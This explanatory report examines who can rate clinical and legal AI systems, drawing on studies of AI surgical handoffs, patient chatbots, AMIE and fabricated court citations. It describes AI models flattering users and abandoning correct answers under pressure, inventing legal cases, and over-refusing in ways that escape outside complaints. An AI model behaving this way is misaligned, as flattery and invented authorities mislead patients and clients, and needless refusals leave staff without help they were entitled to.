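Nurses at Children's Health, a hospital system in Dallas, rated the accuracy of surgical summaries written by AI. Surgeons there use an AI tool to turn their notes into a summary for the nurses who receive the child in intensive care. Lindsey Patto and Brennan Lewis, two of the system's senior nurses, presented an evaluation of 117 summaries at a nursing conference in October 2026. *Pediatric nurses put AI-generated surgical handoffs to the test* (Hagland, 2026) reports on their session.

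The nurses rated summaries written by AI and by the surgeons on nine qualities. The AI summaries did better on seven, including thoroughness, usefulness and ease of understanding, and the presenters described them as significantly better overall. The other two were apparently accuracy and timeliness, since Patto said the AI summaries were "not always accurate or up-to-date".

An overall score can hide this kind of weakness. Suppose the surgeons' summaries scored 4 out of 5 on every quality, while the AI summaries scored 4.5 on seven qualities and 3.5 on the other two, accuracy and timeliness. The AI summaries would score higher overall, 4.3 to 4.0, despite doing worse on the two qualities most likely to affect a child's safety. A well-written summary that lists yesterday's drug dose may be more dangerous than a clumsy one with the same error, because the reader has less reason to doubt it.

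The nurses also noticed effects on their own work. The AI tool spells out abbreviations, which makes the summaries clearer but slower to read. Patto said some of the wording makes nurses pause and wonder whether it is what the surgeon meant. A reviewer who doesn't have to act on the summary as a child arrives from surgery might call the same wording clear and correct.

This evaluation only partly tests ratings from users. The nurses had a user's knowledge, but they assessed finished documents, much as expert reviewers do. They could probably tell which summaries the AI had written, because those had no abbreviations, so their attitudes to AI may have influenced the scores. A nurse who wasn't in the operating theatre also can't always tell whether a summary is accurate. She can see when it conflicts with the chart or the child's condition, but she could miss other errors. The surgeon is better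 placed to catch those, which is a reason to ask both groups.

### Silent corrections and patients who give up

*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) describes many of the problems that the trial questionnaires left out. Wells and Park wrote the report for the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation critical of the AI industry. They collected examples of AI tools from focus groups with nurses and from industry and news sources, refined the list with workshop feedback, and examined three tools for scheduling, patient monitoring and charting in depth.

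The report opens with a night shift worked by Susan, a fictional nurse whose experiences combine those of real nurses. A remote "virtual nurse" interrupts her visit to one patient and sends her to another. Susan looks for errors in AI-written chart summaries and orders, and suggests corrections. An AI discharge program can't understand an older man's accent. He doesn't understand how to arrange his follow-up appointments and throws a shoe at the screen.

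An expert who reads the AI's outputs could miss each of these events. The alert that interrupted Susan may have been correct, but it disrupted the care of a patient whom it didn't mention. A reviewer who saw only the final chart might credit the AI with Susan's corrections. The failed discharge conversation might leave a few garbled lines, or no transcript if the patient never managed to start, so a review of completed conversations would leave out the patients whom the tool served worst.

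Hospitals could find some of these failures without asking staff. If they keep both the AI's draft and the version the nurse signs, they can count her corrections. Penda's first audit compared the record before the advice, the advice, and the final record. Hospitals can also use logs to count how many patients abandon a discharge program, but not to tell whether those patients went home confused.

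Susan's shift shows what can go wrong, but not how often. Because she is a composite, nobody can check the events against a particular hospital's records. The AI Now Institute also has a position to defend, having argued in *Expanding Our AI and Healthcare Portfolio* that regulation of healthcare AI is insufficient.

The report isn't independent of the nurses' unions either. Wells and Park say that employers often expect nurses to use untested tools without guidance on who is responsible for errors, citing, among other sources, a survey by National Nurses United, a US union. They also share the view, which Bonnie Castillo stated on the union's behalf, that the US has no shortage of nurses. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*, the union is one of the most outspoken labour critics of AI in hospitals, though it accepts that AI could help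 its members. It campaigns for more nurses and for legally required staffing levels, so it has an interest in showing that software can't replace nurses. Its members' observations may still be accurate, but the people it surveys are not a neutral sample.

### What the nurse surveys measure

In early 2024, more than 2,300 nurses responded to a survey by the union National Nurses United. Half of them worked for employers that used algorithms to estimate how ill patients were and how much nursing they needed (Advisory Board, 2024). Of these nurses, 69% said their own assessments differed from the computer's. Sixty percent of all respondents doubted their employers would put patient safety first when introducing new technology (National Nurses United, 2024).

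The 69% is a share of nurses, so a nurse who disagreed with the algorithm once a month could count as much as one who disagreed every hour. We also can't tell from the survey who was right. The algorithm could plausibly be wrong, though, because its estimates depend on nurses entering information as they go. If a patient deteriorates and the nurse attends to him before updating the chart, the algorithm will use old data just when he needs more care. A reviewer who compared the estimate with the chart at that moment would find that they matched.

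Other surveys have mainly asked nurses whether they use AI and whether it saves them time. Incredible Health, a nurse-recruitment company, surveyed 2,240 US nurses for its 2026 report and found that 44% used AI, up from 15% in 2025, according to EMARKETER's *Nurses' AI use surges, but training and time-savings lag as skepticism remains* (2026). Some 65%, presumably of those who used AI, used general chatbots such as ChatGPT, while 34% used tools made for healthcare. A hospital that reviews only the systems it has bought could therefore miss much of the AI its nurses rely on.

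Almost half of the nurses who used AI said it saved them little or no time, according to beSpacific's *Annual State of Nursing Report* (2026). Like the OrthoPilot questions, this survey question can't distinguish a tool that does little from one that saves time that nurses then spend correcting its output. Training may help, since 24% of nurses with thoughtful employer training saved more than an hour a day, compared with 16% of those without training, but employers that train their staff well may also buy better tools.

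Black Book Research's *Nurses Week Report* (2026) describes a survey of 118 nurse managers, who were open to AI documentation if it cut duplicate charting, left nurses in control and didn't shift legal risk onto them. The findings come from a market-research firm's press release and concern what managers want, so they are weak evidence about how the tools perform. The managers' concern about legal risk suggests that nurses may hesitate to give honest feedback, because a nurse who reports correcting an AI system's errors also admits that she might have missed some.

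### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis alerts are the best-known case of a clinical algorithm that disappointed after hospitals adopted it. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment matters. Many US hospitals installed a sepsis-prediction algorithm from Epic, an electronic health records company. Later evaluations found it substantially less accurate than Epic's marketing had suggested, according to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*. Epic says that the model improved outcomes in studies in clinical settings, and that a second version performs better.

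Nurses may be the first to notice when a sepsis alert is inaccurate, because they answer the alerts and will soon suspect a problem if they keep finding stable patients. This gives only limited support for staff ratings, however, because researchers can measure an alert's accuracy without asking nurses, by comparing its warnings with what later happened to the patients. Researchers may do this better than nurses can, because nurses see the false alarms but may never learn about patients who developed sepsis without an alert.

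Nurses would add different information, such as how long a false alarm takes to handle, which patient waits meanwhile, and whether colleagues have begun to dismiss alerts without reading them. Clinicians at Penda ignored good alerts, and staff at a hospital with many false alarms would have a better reason to ignore them.

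## What patients can and cannot judge about clinical AI

Patients who use a clinical AI system know things that nurses and reviewers often can't see, such as whether they managed to say what worried them, whether they could follow the advice and what happened afterwards. But they usually can't check whether the advice was correct. If a system tells a man with chest pain from a heart attack to take an antacid, he can still truthfully report that the instructions were clear and the tone was kind.

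### Patients and clinicians rating the same conversations

The most direct comparison of the two groups involves a chatbot that helps people prepare for a medical appointment. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) analysed 866 health conversations that 802 US adults held in the Google Health app. Everyone used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. For a randomly chosen fifth, the model had only minimal instructions to answer health questions without diagnosing. For the rest, it followed set steps, such as asking about the patient's health, explaining what to expect at the visit and suggesting questions for the doctor.

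Participants rated the experience right after the conversation. Three primary care clinicians, who did not know the study's design, later rated 272 completed conversations, one clinician per conversation. After 14 days, the researchers asked participants whether they had seen a doctor and how the visit had gone.

| Measure | Rated by | Minimal chatbot | Structured chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt prepared for the visit | Patients | 57.0% | 73.8% |
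| Felt confident about what to ask | Patients | 67.1% | 81.4% |
| Satisfied with the tool | Patients | 62.0% | 74.0% |
| Comprehensive | Clinicians | 50.6% | 67.2% |
| Fitted the patient's health and goals | Clinicians | 90.4% | 98.9% |
| Medically safe | Clinicians | 96.4% | 93.7% (no significant difference) |
| Appropriate | Clinicians | 91.6% | 93.7% (no significant difference) |
| Visit matched expectations, day 14 | Patients | 69.2% | 78.3% (no significant difference) |
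| Raised the prepared topics, day 14 | Patients | 69.2% | 71.7% (no significant difference) |

Patients and clinicians agreed that the structured chatbot was better, so a manager choosing between the two versions could have relied on either group. But the groups did not clearly agree on which conversations were good. Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation between any of the patients' answers and any of the clinicians' ratings, and concluded that satisfaction can't be used as a measure of clinical quality.

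That conclusion is plausible, but the correlations are weak evidence for it. The researchers tested whether each correlation was above 0.30, not whether it was above zero. Even if patients had rated all 272 conversations, a correlation would have had to be about 0.40 to pass that test. Noise in single ratings would also lower any correlation, as it does between nurses' and doctors' forms. The groups' judgements could therefore be moderately correlated without the study detecting it.

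The study also can't show whether patients notice dangerous advice, because the clinicians marked down only about 15 of the 272 conversations for safety.

Both groups' ratings also leave out many people. About 42% of the conversations ended early, and the clinicians saw none of these. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have left because the chatbot repeated itself or ignored their concerns. Patients completed the first survey for 381 of the 725 conversations with the structured chatbot, and 74% of those who answered felt prepared. The overall share would be 39% if everyone who didn't answer felt unprepared, and 86% if they all felt prepared.

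The follow-up was smaller still, with 95 responses. Only 59 came from people who had seen a clinician, and 13 of those had used the minimal chatbot, so the true rate behind that group's 69.2% could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 87%. The questions were well suited to patients, though, because patients know whether they raised a topic with their doctor, which a clinician can't learn from reading the earlier conversation.

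### AMIE and the GMC patient questionnaire

Google researchers have used the GMC patient questionnaire to evaluate AMIE, an AI system that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses. The first study, *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), used some questions from the form and had actors play patients in typed consultations with AMIE and with primary care doctors. The latest clinical study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), used the full form with real patients at a primary care practice in Boston.

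| Study | Ratings by patients or actors | Ratings by doctors |
|---|---|---|
| *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* | Actors rated AMIE above the doctors on 24 of 26 questions | Specialists also rated AMIE's conversations above the doctors' |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Most patients rated AMIE favourably, but fewer than half thought it honest and trustworthy, or thought it would keep their information confidential | Doctors gave the top mark for addressing concerns in all 98 conversations and for empathy in 92. They rated AMIE higher than patients did on all four questions that both groups answered |

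The first comparison gave AMIE an advantage because the doctors had to type, which is not how they normally consult. A later study with actors, *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), let both AMIE and the doctors use video. On a scale from 0 to 1, AMIE and the doctors scored almost the same for politeness (0.89 and 0.88), putting the patient at ease (0.84 and 0.82) and listening (0.87 each). AMIE scored clearly higher for assessing the patient's condition (0.91 and 0.81). AMIE's early lead on manner may therefore have come partly from making the doctors type. Its remaining lead was on assessing the condition, which patients are less able to judge than the other three qualities.

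The same study suggests that questions about manner can detect real differences. AMIE scored 0.84 for putting patients at ease by video and 0.76 by text, a statistically significant difference. Actors can plausibly judge whether they were put at ease, although they aren't ill and won't face the consequences of the advice.

In Boston, 100 ill patients chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent-care appointment, and the researchers analysed the 98 who attended. The doctors who rated the conversations gave almost perfect marks, so patients could hardly have rated AMIE higher. The gap on empathy may also reflect what each group could observe, since a doctor can see from a transcript that AMIE wrote a sympathetic sentence, but only the patient knows whether it was comforting. Another explanation, suggested by Brodeur and colleagues, is that the doctors were impressed because they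 knew how much doctors miss when taking a patient's history.

The patients' ratings may be too high as well. The researchers paid the patients to take part, and a doctor watched each conversation by video link. The doctor then answered the patient's questions and corrected any errors before the patient filled in the form, so some ratings may partly reflect the doctor's reassurance.

Parts of the GMC form did not suit AMIE. On four questions, including those about involving the patient in decisions and arranging treatment, more than 20% of patients answered that they couldn't rate AMIE or that the question didn't apply. The researchers had told AMIE to leave treatment decisions to the doctor. Few patients rated AMIE negatively on confidentiality and honesty, but many were neutral. Neutral may be the most sensible answer about confidentiality, since patients can't see where their data go.

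Patients also had to judge AMIE's assessment of their condition when they could hardly have known whether it was right. They filled in the form straight after the chat, and a panel of doctors settled the final diagnosis from medical records eight weeks later. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses lacked the right one in 10 of the 98 cases, and its first suggestion was wrong in 43.

The Boston study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the same patients would have rated a human interviewer higher. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces a larger randomized trial with Included Health, a US healthcare provider.

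### Whether lay people recognise wrong advice

In an experiment reported in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 96 members of the public rated answers to medical questions without knowing which came from doctors and which from GPT-3, an early language model. Four other doctors had already sorted the AI answers by accuracy.

| Lay rating | Doctors' answers | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
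|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Participants rated the "low accuracy" AI answers slightly lower than the accurate ones, but still about as highly as the doctors' answers. However, the "low accuracy" group could include an answer that one doctor accepted and the other three marked "maybe", so some of these answers may not have been wrong.

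The doctors had a bias too. Six doctors who didn't know the source of the answers found no significant difference between the AI and human ones. Three who did know rated the AI answers lower for accuracy, strength and completeness. Where possible, expert reviewers should therefore not know which answers came from the AI.

A newer study suggests that lay people can do better. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 short chatbot conversations about common problems such as heartburn and chest pain. Five contained inaccurate advice. The share of participants who agreed that the advice was accurate ranged from 11% to 36% for these five conversations and from 62% to 87% for the others. Participants also trusted the inaccurate advice less, by about two points on a seven-point scale.

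The two studies' results probably differ because the errors were of different kinds. Denecke and Gabarron asked an AI tool to write inaccurate advice and judged its accuracy themselves, without a clinician's check. Deliberate errors may be easier to spot than those a system makes when asked for accurate advice. Their participants did worse on some serious problems. About 77% disagreed that the inaccurate heartburn advice was accurate, but only 42% disagreed when the inaccurate advice was about chest pain, and the same share when it was about a headache with disturbed vision.

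Even the more encouraging results suggest that patients would be poor at detecting rare errors. Participants rejected the advice in the five inaccurate conversations 58% of the time, but they also rejected accurate advice 14% of the time. Suppose patients rejected a deployed system's answers at these rates, and 20 of every 1,000 answers were wrong. They would flag about 12 of the 20 wrong answers and more than 130 of the 980 right ones, so only about 8% of the flags would be correct. A hospital could still use the flags to choose which conversations clinicians should check first, since a flagged answer would be about four times as likely to be wrong as an average one.

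It is also unclear how a hospital could pick patients who are better judges of clinical AI. In Denecke and Gabarron's study, age, confidence in understanding health information and previous use of medical chatbots were not significantly related to trust. People who use a system regularly may be especially poor critics. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), most respondents trusted chatbots at least somewhat on each of several subjects, including health, and regular users trusted them most.

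Doctors and lay people sometimes appear to disagree because researchers ask them different things. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had five doctors and ten lay people rate the same 90 answers, written by three AI models to real patients' questions. The doctors rated some models higher than others, while the lay people rated all three favourably. But the doctors judged accuracy and potential harm, whereas the lay people judged whether the answers were trustworthy, easy to understand and easy to act on, and all three models may well have written clearly.

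Evaluators with medical training can also disagree about errors. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, evaluators at three skill levels compared answers from doctors and ChatGPT to 70 questions about drug treatment. They almost always agreed that the doctor's answer was better. But the beginner found factual errors in 46% of the chatbot's answers, the advanced evaluator in 33% and the expert in 56%. Their agreement on which answers contained errors was only 0.49, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Choosing the better of two answers seems much easier than identifying a factual error.

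### Patients' and clinicians' ratings of AI-written messages

Some hospitals use AI to draft replies to patients' online messages, which a clinician can edit before sending. Patients tend to like these replies. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,455 people, who rated AI-written replies 0.30 points higher for satisfaction than human ones on a five-point scale. But satisfaction was lower when the researchers said AI had written the reply than when they said a human had. A hospital that starts telling patients about its AI could see its satisfaction scores fall even though the messages haven't changed.

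The gap was wider in *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, where satisfaction averaged 3.96 for AI replies and 3.05 for clinicians' replies. The AI replies were nearly six times as long. Clinicians' longer replies were rated higher than their shorter ones, so busy clinicians may have scored lower because they wrote less. Length made no clear difference among the AI replies, perhaps because they were all long enough.

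*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study in which both lay volunteers and clinicians liked the AI replies. The 30 volunteers rated satisfaction, while the six clinicians rated empathy and information quality and gave an AI system the best scores. The volunteers had not sent the messages, so they could judge how a reply read but not whether it solved the sender's problem.

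Clinicians are less enthusiastic when they have to send the drafts themselves. The same review describes a trial in two departments where staff used only 20% of the drafts on average and complained about tone, relevance and accuracy. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, likewise found that staff in live trials used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they sent. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, another review, reports that patients often valued the extra detail in AI answers, while clinicians found occasional inaccuracies and rated a few answers as potentially harmful.

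A patient may like a long, friendly AI-drafted reply even if it recommends a drug that conflicts with another prescription. The clinician responsible for the reply can check it against the chart. If patients see only the edited version, their ratings reflect the clinician's corrections as well as the AI's draft.

### Higher ratings for flattering answers

An AI system can also earn good ratings by agreeing with people. In two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated flattering answers 9% higher in quality than other answers and said they were 13% more likely to use the flattering system again.

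Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, created four versions of one model by changing its instructions. One put accuracy first, one had no special instructions and two were flattering to different degrees. They then tested how well each version kept to the truth when a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, the one with no special instructions 60% and the most flattering one 9%.

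Two hundred people then discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of the versions. The accuracy-first version averaged 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most flattering one. People also found the accuracy-first version less satisfying than the other three and trusted it less than the ordinary one. Ratings of the ordinary and most flattering versions did not differ significantly, although the two differed greatly in how easily they gave up a correct answer.

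This doesn't prove that people prefer falsehoods, because the discussions were about opinions and participants had little chance to catch the flattering version in an error. The accuracy-first instructions may also have made the model blunter, and a more tactful version might have scored better. A medical system has the same problem when it has to tell a patient something unwelcome.

More specific questions may help. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging AI more often called its advice objective. People could apparently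 distinguish a pleasant conversation from useful advice when asked about each separately.

The bias may also be smaller in ordinary use. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three large collections of people's choices between AI answers. The preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average, and the difference was often largest where agreement was appropriate. For example, an AI should agree with a patient who has correctly recognised an allergic reaction.

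None of these experiments tested medical advice, so their relevance to patients is an inference. But a patient with a cold may want antibiotics and give a higher rating to a system that recommends them, and training a model on such ratings could make it more flattering. Doctors who supervised AMIE in Boston raised a similar concern, that it might validate patients' health anxiety too readily, but they described this risk as hypothetical.

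### What only patients can report

Patients are poor judges of medical accuracy, but they can correct errors about themselves. During one Boston conversation, AMIE treated the date of a patient's past surgery as a future date. The supervising doctor corrected this, but the patient also knew when the operation had happened. Two other patients wanted help with a different problem from the one in their charts, so a reviewer who relied on those charts would have started from the wrong complaint.

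Patients can also report that they didn't finish a conversation. Of the 114 who started with AMIE, 14 did not complete it. Seven had technical problems or departed from the study's procedure, the system failed for five, and two were ineligible because they had a different problem. Brodeur and colleagues think the study understates such barriers because it accepted only people with a laptop or desktop computer. Patients also had to have English as their primary language, and everyone typed, so the study couldn't have detected speech recognition failing on an accent, which is what kept the fictional patient in *AI Comes for Nursing* from using a discharge program.

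A transcript of a failed spoken conversation may show only what the software recorded the patient as saying. If it recorded "fifteen" when she said "fifty", the exchange might look sensible to a reviewer. The patient would know that the reply didn't match what she had said, unless she assumed that she had misunderstood.

Other failures appear only when patients try to follow the advice. Suppose a system tells an older woman to keep her leg raised for a week after an operation. A surgeon may consider the advice correct, but the woman lives alone and has to climb two flights of stairs to reach her kitchen. Unless she mentions this in the conversation, a reviewer has no way of knowing it.

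Patients can report harm that occurs after discharge only if someone asks them later. Patients in the OrthoPilot trial rated the rehabilitation guidance when they left hospital, before they had tried to follow it at home. Tan and colleagues asked again after two weeks, but their survey covered only 11% of the conversations. A hospital could telephone a random sample of patients, including those who had abandoned the conversation, instead of relying on an app notification. It should ask about events, such as a return to hospital, because patients don't always recognise a complication.

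### Which questions to ask

A patient questionnaire for clinical AI could ask about these experiences and leave the medical judgements to others. Nobody has tested the following set as a whole.

| Subject | Ask the patient | When | Leave to someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Did you finish the conversation? If not, what stopped you? | Straight away | How many people quit (system logs) |
| Being heard | Was there anything important that you couldn't say, or that the system ignored? | Straight away | Whether the system asked the right medical questions (clinicians) |
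| Personal facts | Did the system get anything wrong about your symptoms, medicines or history? | Straight away | Whether it interpreted those facts correctly (clinicians) |
| Understanding | What will you do next, and what would make you seek urgent help? | Straight away | Whether that plan is safe (clinicians) |
| Following the advice | Were you able to do it? What got in the way? | After two weeks | Whether the advice was appropriate (clinicians) |
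| What happened next | Did you get worse, need more care or hear something different from a clinician? | After two weeks and again after eight | Whether the diagnosis was right (review of later records) |
| Privacy | Did you hold anything back because you were worried about privacy? | Straight away | Whether the data are secure (security auditors) |

Patients answer the question about understanding by stating their plan, because they can be wrong about having understood. In Shekar and colleagues' experiment, participants said they understood the AI answers better than the doctors' answers, whether or not the AI answers were accurate. A clinician can check a stated plan. If the man with chest pain answers that he will take an antacid and go to bed, a clinician who reads this promptly can call him back.

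Hospitals can still ask whether patients were satisfied, because an unpleasant system may drive people away. They should report satisfaction separately from any measure of safety, so that a friendly tone can't raise the safety score.

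## Who could rate a legal AI system

Clients who use a legal AI system are in much the same position as patients. A tenant who asks a chatbot about an eviction notice can tell whether it got her rent arrears wrong, but usually not whether it applied the right law. Opposing lawyers, whose clients pay them to find faults in the work, are another group of raters, one with no counterpart in medicine.

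The table shows what each group would normally see. It is based on how lawyers and courts divide their work, not on tests of AI systems.

| Rater group | Can see | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | Whether the system understood their situation, and what happened when they followed the advice | Whether the advice was legally correct |
| Supervising lawyers | Drafts before anyone corrects them, and whether a cited case supports the argument | Facts the client mentioned but the draft left out |
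| Paralegals | Repeated small faults, such as wrong dates and forms, and the time it takes to fix them | Whether the legal strategy is sound |
| Opposing counsel | Errors and weak arguments in the documents they receive | Private advice and earlier drafts |
| Judges | How the arguments hold up against the other side's | Disputes that settle or never reach court |
| Court staff | Defective forms, and the number and length of filings | The advice behind a filing |

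Lawyers who use legal AI tools see errors that are caught before the work leaves the office. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a US public defender described research tools that write plausible text but often cite cases that don't support it. Another asked ChatGPT for a section of Washington's state code, got the wrong one, and reached the answer fairly quickly by "babysitting" ChatGPT. Someone who read only the finished document would not know about the first attempt, as with errors that nurses silently correct.

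Court staff can notice when too many documents are being filed. *GenAI, Fake Law & Fallout* (2025), from the UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession, reviewed 520 court cases involving generative AI in ten countries and found four recurring problems, including "flooding" with long, often incoherent documents. An expert who reviewed one such document might consider it merely wordy, but a clerk who had received fifteen in the same dispute would see a more serious fault.

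### Who catches invented citations

Language models sometimes invent court decisions, and some lawyers and litigants cite these in filings without checking them. Invented citations are a good test of the rater groups because anyone with a legal database can check whether a case exists. By contrast, expert reviewers of medical records often disagree about whether there was an error.

The main public count is Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. Charlotin had identified 1,522 cases by the end of May 2026. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that the database listed 2,203 by October, including 1,264 from 2026. That month, Vaquill AI, a legal data company, counted 1,492 US entries, of which 885 involved people without a lawyer and 587 involved lawyers. *76 UK Cases of AI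 Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026) gives a UK total that includes suspected cases.

These totals don't show who noticed the fakes. Pfefferkorn, in *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, analysed 114 US cases in which opposing counsel, the court or both had identified errors in a lawyer's filing, but did not count how often each had done so. No published study appears to have made that count, so the main evidence is individual cases.

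Opposing lawyers noticed the fake citations in several cases. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, opposing counsel and the court challenged the citations, and the lawyers who had filed them then produced copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also invented. In a London housing case, the housing authority's solicitor spotted five fake citations, according to the New Zealand Law Society's *Case Law AI*. The barrister who cited them denied using AI. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a trademark case in which opposing counsel found 13 fake citations and eight real cases with invented quotations.

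In other cases, opposing lawyers missed the fictitious citations. In *Nuvola v. Wright*, a Minnesota judge found non-existent cases by looking up the key authorities after a hearing at which the opposing lawyer had said nothing about them. The lawyer admitted that he had not reviewed the cases his opponent cited. The judge wrote that courts should not be "the last line of defense" against fictional cases, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Obligation to Cite-Check the Cases Cited by the Other Side* (2026) reports. In *Landberg v. City of New York*, appeal judges found at least three apparently fictitious cases and ten that misrepresented the law. Lawyers for two opponents had missed them, according to UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*. The city's lawyer said she had read the brief but concentrated on the part that concerned her client.

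Sometimes the opposing lawyer and the court both miss a fake case. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* describes a California dispute over a pet dog in which one lawyer cited two invented cases in a letter. The other lawyer replied without noticing, then cited the same cases in a proposed order that went against her own client's interests, and the trial judge adopted it. Her client challenged the fake cases on appeal, but the appeal court held that he had forfeited the point because his own lawyer had submitted them.

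We can't estimate the opponents' sensitivity from these stories. A judge who has discovered a fake has a reason to criticise the lawyer who missed it. If an opponent telephones the other side and gets a fake withdrawn, there may be no published decision. The UNSW Centre lists such early corrections among the reasons its 520 cases are probably only the "tip of the iceberg". Fakes that nobody notices are also missing from these stories.

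Courts could roughly estimate how many fakes go undetected if opponents and clerks checked the same filings separately and recorded what they found. Suppose opponents found 60 fakes and clerks found 50, with 30 found by both. The opponents would have caught 30 of the clerks' 50, or 60%. If they caught 60% of all fakes, the total would be 100. The two groups together found 80, so they would have missed 20. This assumes that one group's chance of catching a fake doesn't depend on whether the other group caught it. But both would probably catch the most obvious fakes, so the true number missed would be higher.

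### What opponents have an incentive to report

Opponents don't check every citation, because checking costs money. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, notes that many citations support uncontroversial points, and that even with software a lawyer must examine each apparent error and rule out typing mistakes. Suppose checking a brief costs $800 and one brief in 100 contains a fake citation. Opponents would spend $80,000 for each fake they found, although reading the cases would also help them answer the other side's arguments.

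Courts have started to make lawyers pay for some of this work. A law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the opposing firm that discovered their fake citations, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. A New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to those who had discovered his fake citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. These payments cover work on the affected case but don't cover the 99 checks that found nothing.

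Courts also penalise lawyers who miss an opponent's fake citations. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California court declined to award fees to the winning side, partly because its lawyers had not reported the other side's invented citations. Barago (2026) concludes in *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street* that lawyers can no longer assume the authorities cited by the other side exist. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal that sanctioning lawyers whose own filings are accurate would be a "slippery slope".

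An opposing lawyer has little reason to report errors that help their own client. If a legal AI system leaves out a tenant's strongest defence, the landlord's lawyer may notice and say nothing. The omission could harm the tenant more than a fake citation on a minor point, but it would be missing from the opposing lawyer's feedback. A supervising lawyer is much more likely to report it.

Opponents may also criticise good work. A lawyer whose job is to defeat an argument will call it weak, so that lawyer's mark out of five would be almost useless. A specific allegation is more useful because somebody can check it, whatever the lawyer's motive. If the landlord's lawyer reports that page 6 of the tenant's brief cites a case that doesn't exist, somebody can look for the case.

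### Real cases that don't support the argument

An AI system can cite a real case for something the court never decided. Demir reports that this happened in 933 of the 2,203 matters in the public database, or 42%. Anyone can find out that a case is invented by looking it up, but catching this error requires reading and understanding the decision, so opponents and courts are probably more likely to miss it.

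In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested which citation errors software can find. They inserted errors into excerpts from real legal briefs and added AI-written summaries of court decisions, for a total of 4,499 citations, 1,107 of them faulty. GPT-5, a 2025 model that could search legal databases during the test, found 84% of the errors. It caught 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misrepresented decisions, but only 53% of wrong page references. The best system was reliable at finding cases that didn't exist.

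GPT-5 also raised many false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, was 55%. If the F1 score and sensitivity cover the same citations, about 41% of its flags were correct. That share would be lower in ordinary filings if fewer than a quarter of their citations are faulty. Software like this could take over the search for invented cases, where its answers are easy to confirm, while opponents and supervising lawyers judge whether a real case supports the argument.

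Checking one AI system's work with another can also give false confidence. The UNSW Centre describes an Australian lawyer who researched with Claude, validated the result with Microsoft Copilot, and still filed citations to non-existent cases. The judge added that lawyers must check not only that cases exist, but also that they support the argument and that no higher court has overturned them.

Opponents would also miss the harm an overcautious system does. Demir gave AI models passages from court opinions and asked which of several holdings (statements of what a court decided) belonged to the cited case. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, the correct holding was not listed, so the right answer was "none". Ordinary language models chose a holding in 38% to 86% of these. Jev, a model designed to give a probability for each option, made this mistake in 30%, but it also answered "none" in 26%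 of the questions that had a correct holding.

In practice, a wrong choice could end up in a court filing, where an opponent might find it. An unnecessary "none" would send a lawyer or paralegal back to the database, and nobody outside the office would know. If a company judged a legal AI system only by opponents' complaints, it could improve the system's record by making it refuse more questions, even if staff then spent hours on extra searches.

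### Advice that never reaches a court

Opponents and judges see only disputes that someone pursues. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a tenant that she has no defence to an eviction. She moves out, and her landlord has no reason to question the advice. She may give the chatbot a high rating for saving her the cost of a case she thinks she would have lost. An experienced housing lawyer who read the conversation could recognise the error if the tenant had mentioned the facts that gave her a defence.

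Other legal errors take years to appear. A badly drafted contract clause may do no harm until the parties fall out, and a defect in a will may go unnoticed until the client has died. The patient questionnaires described earlier could ask about harm after two or eight weeks, but no client survey could wait years. For wills and contracts, expert review of the document has a clear advantage over feedback from users.

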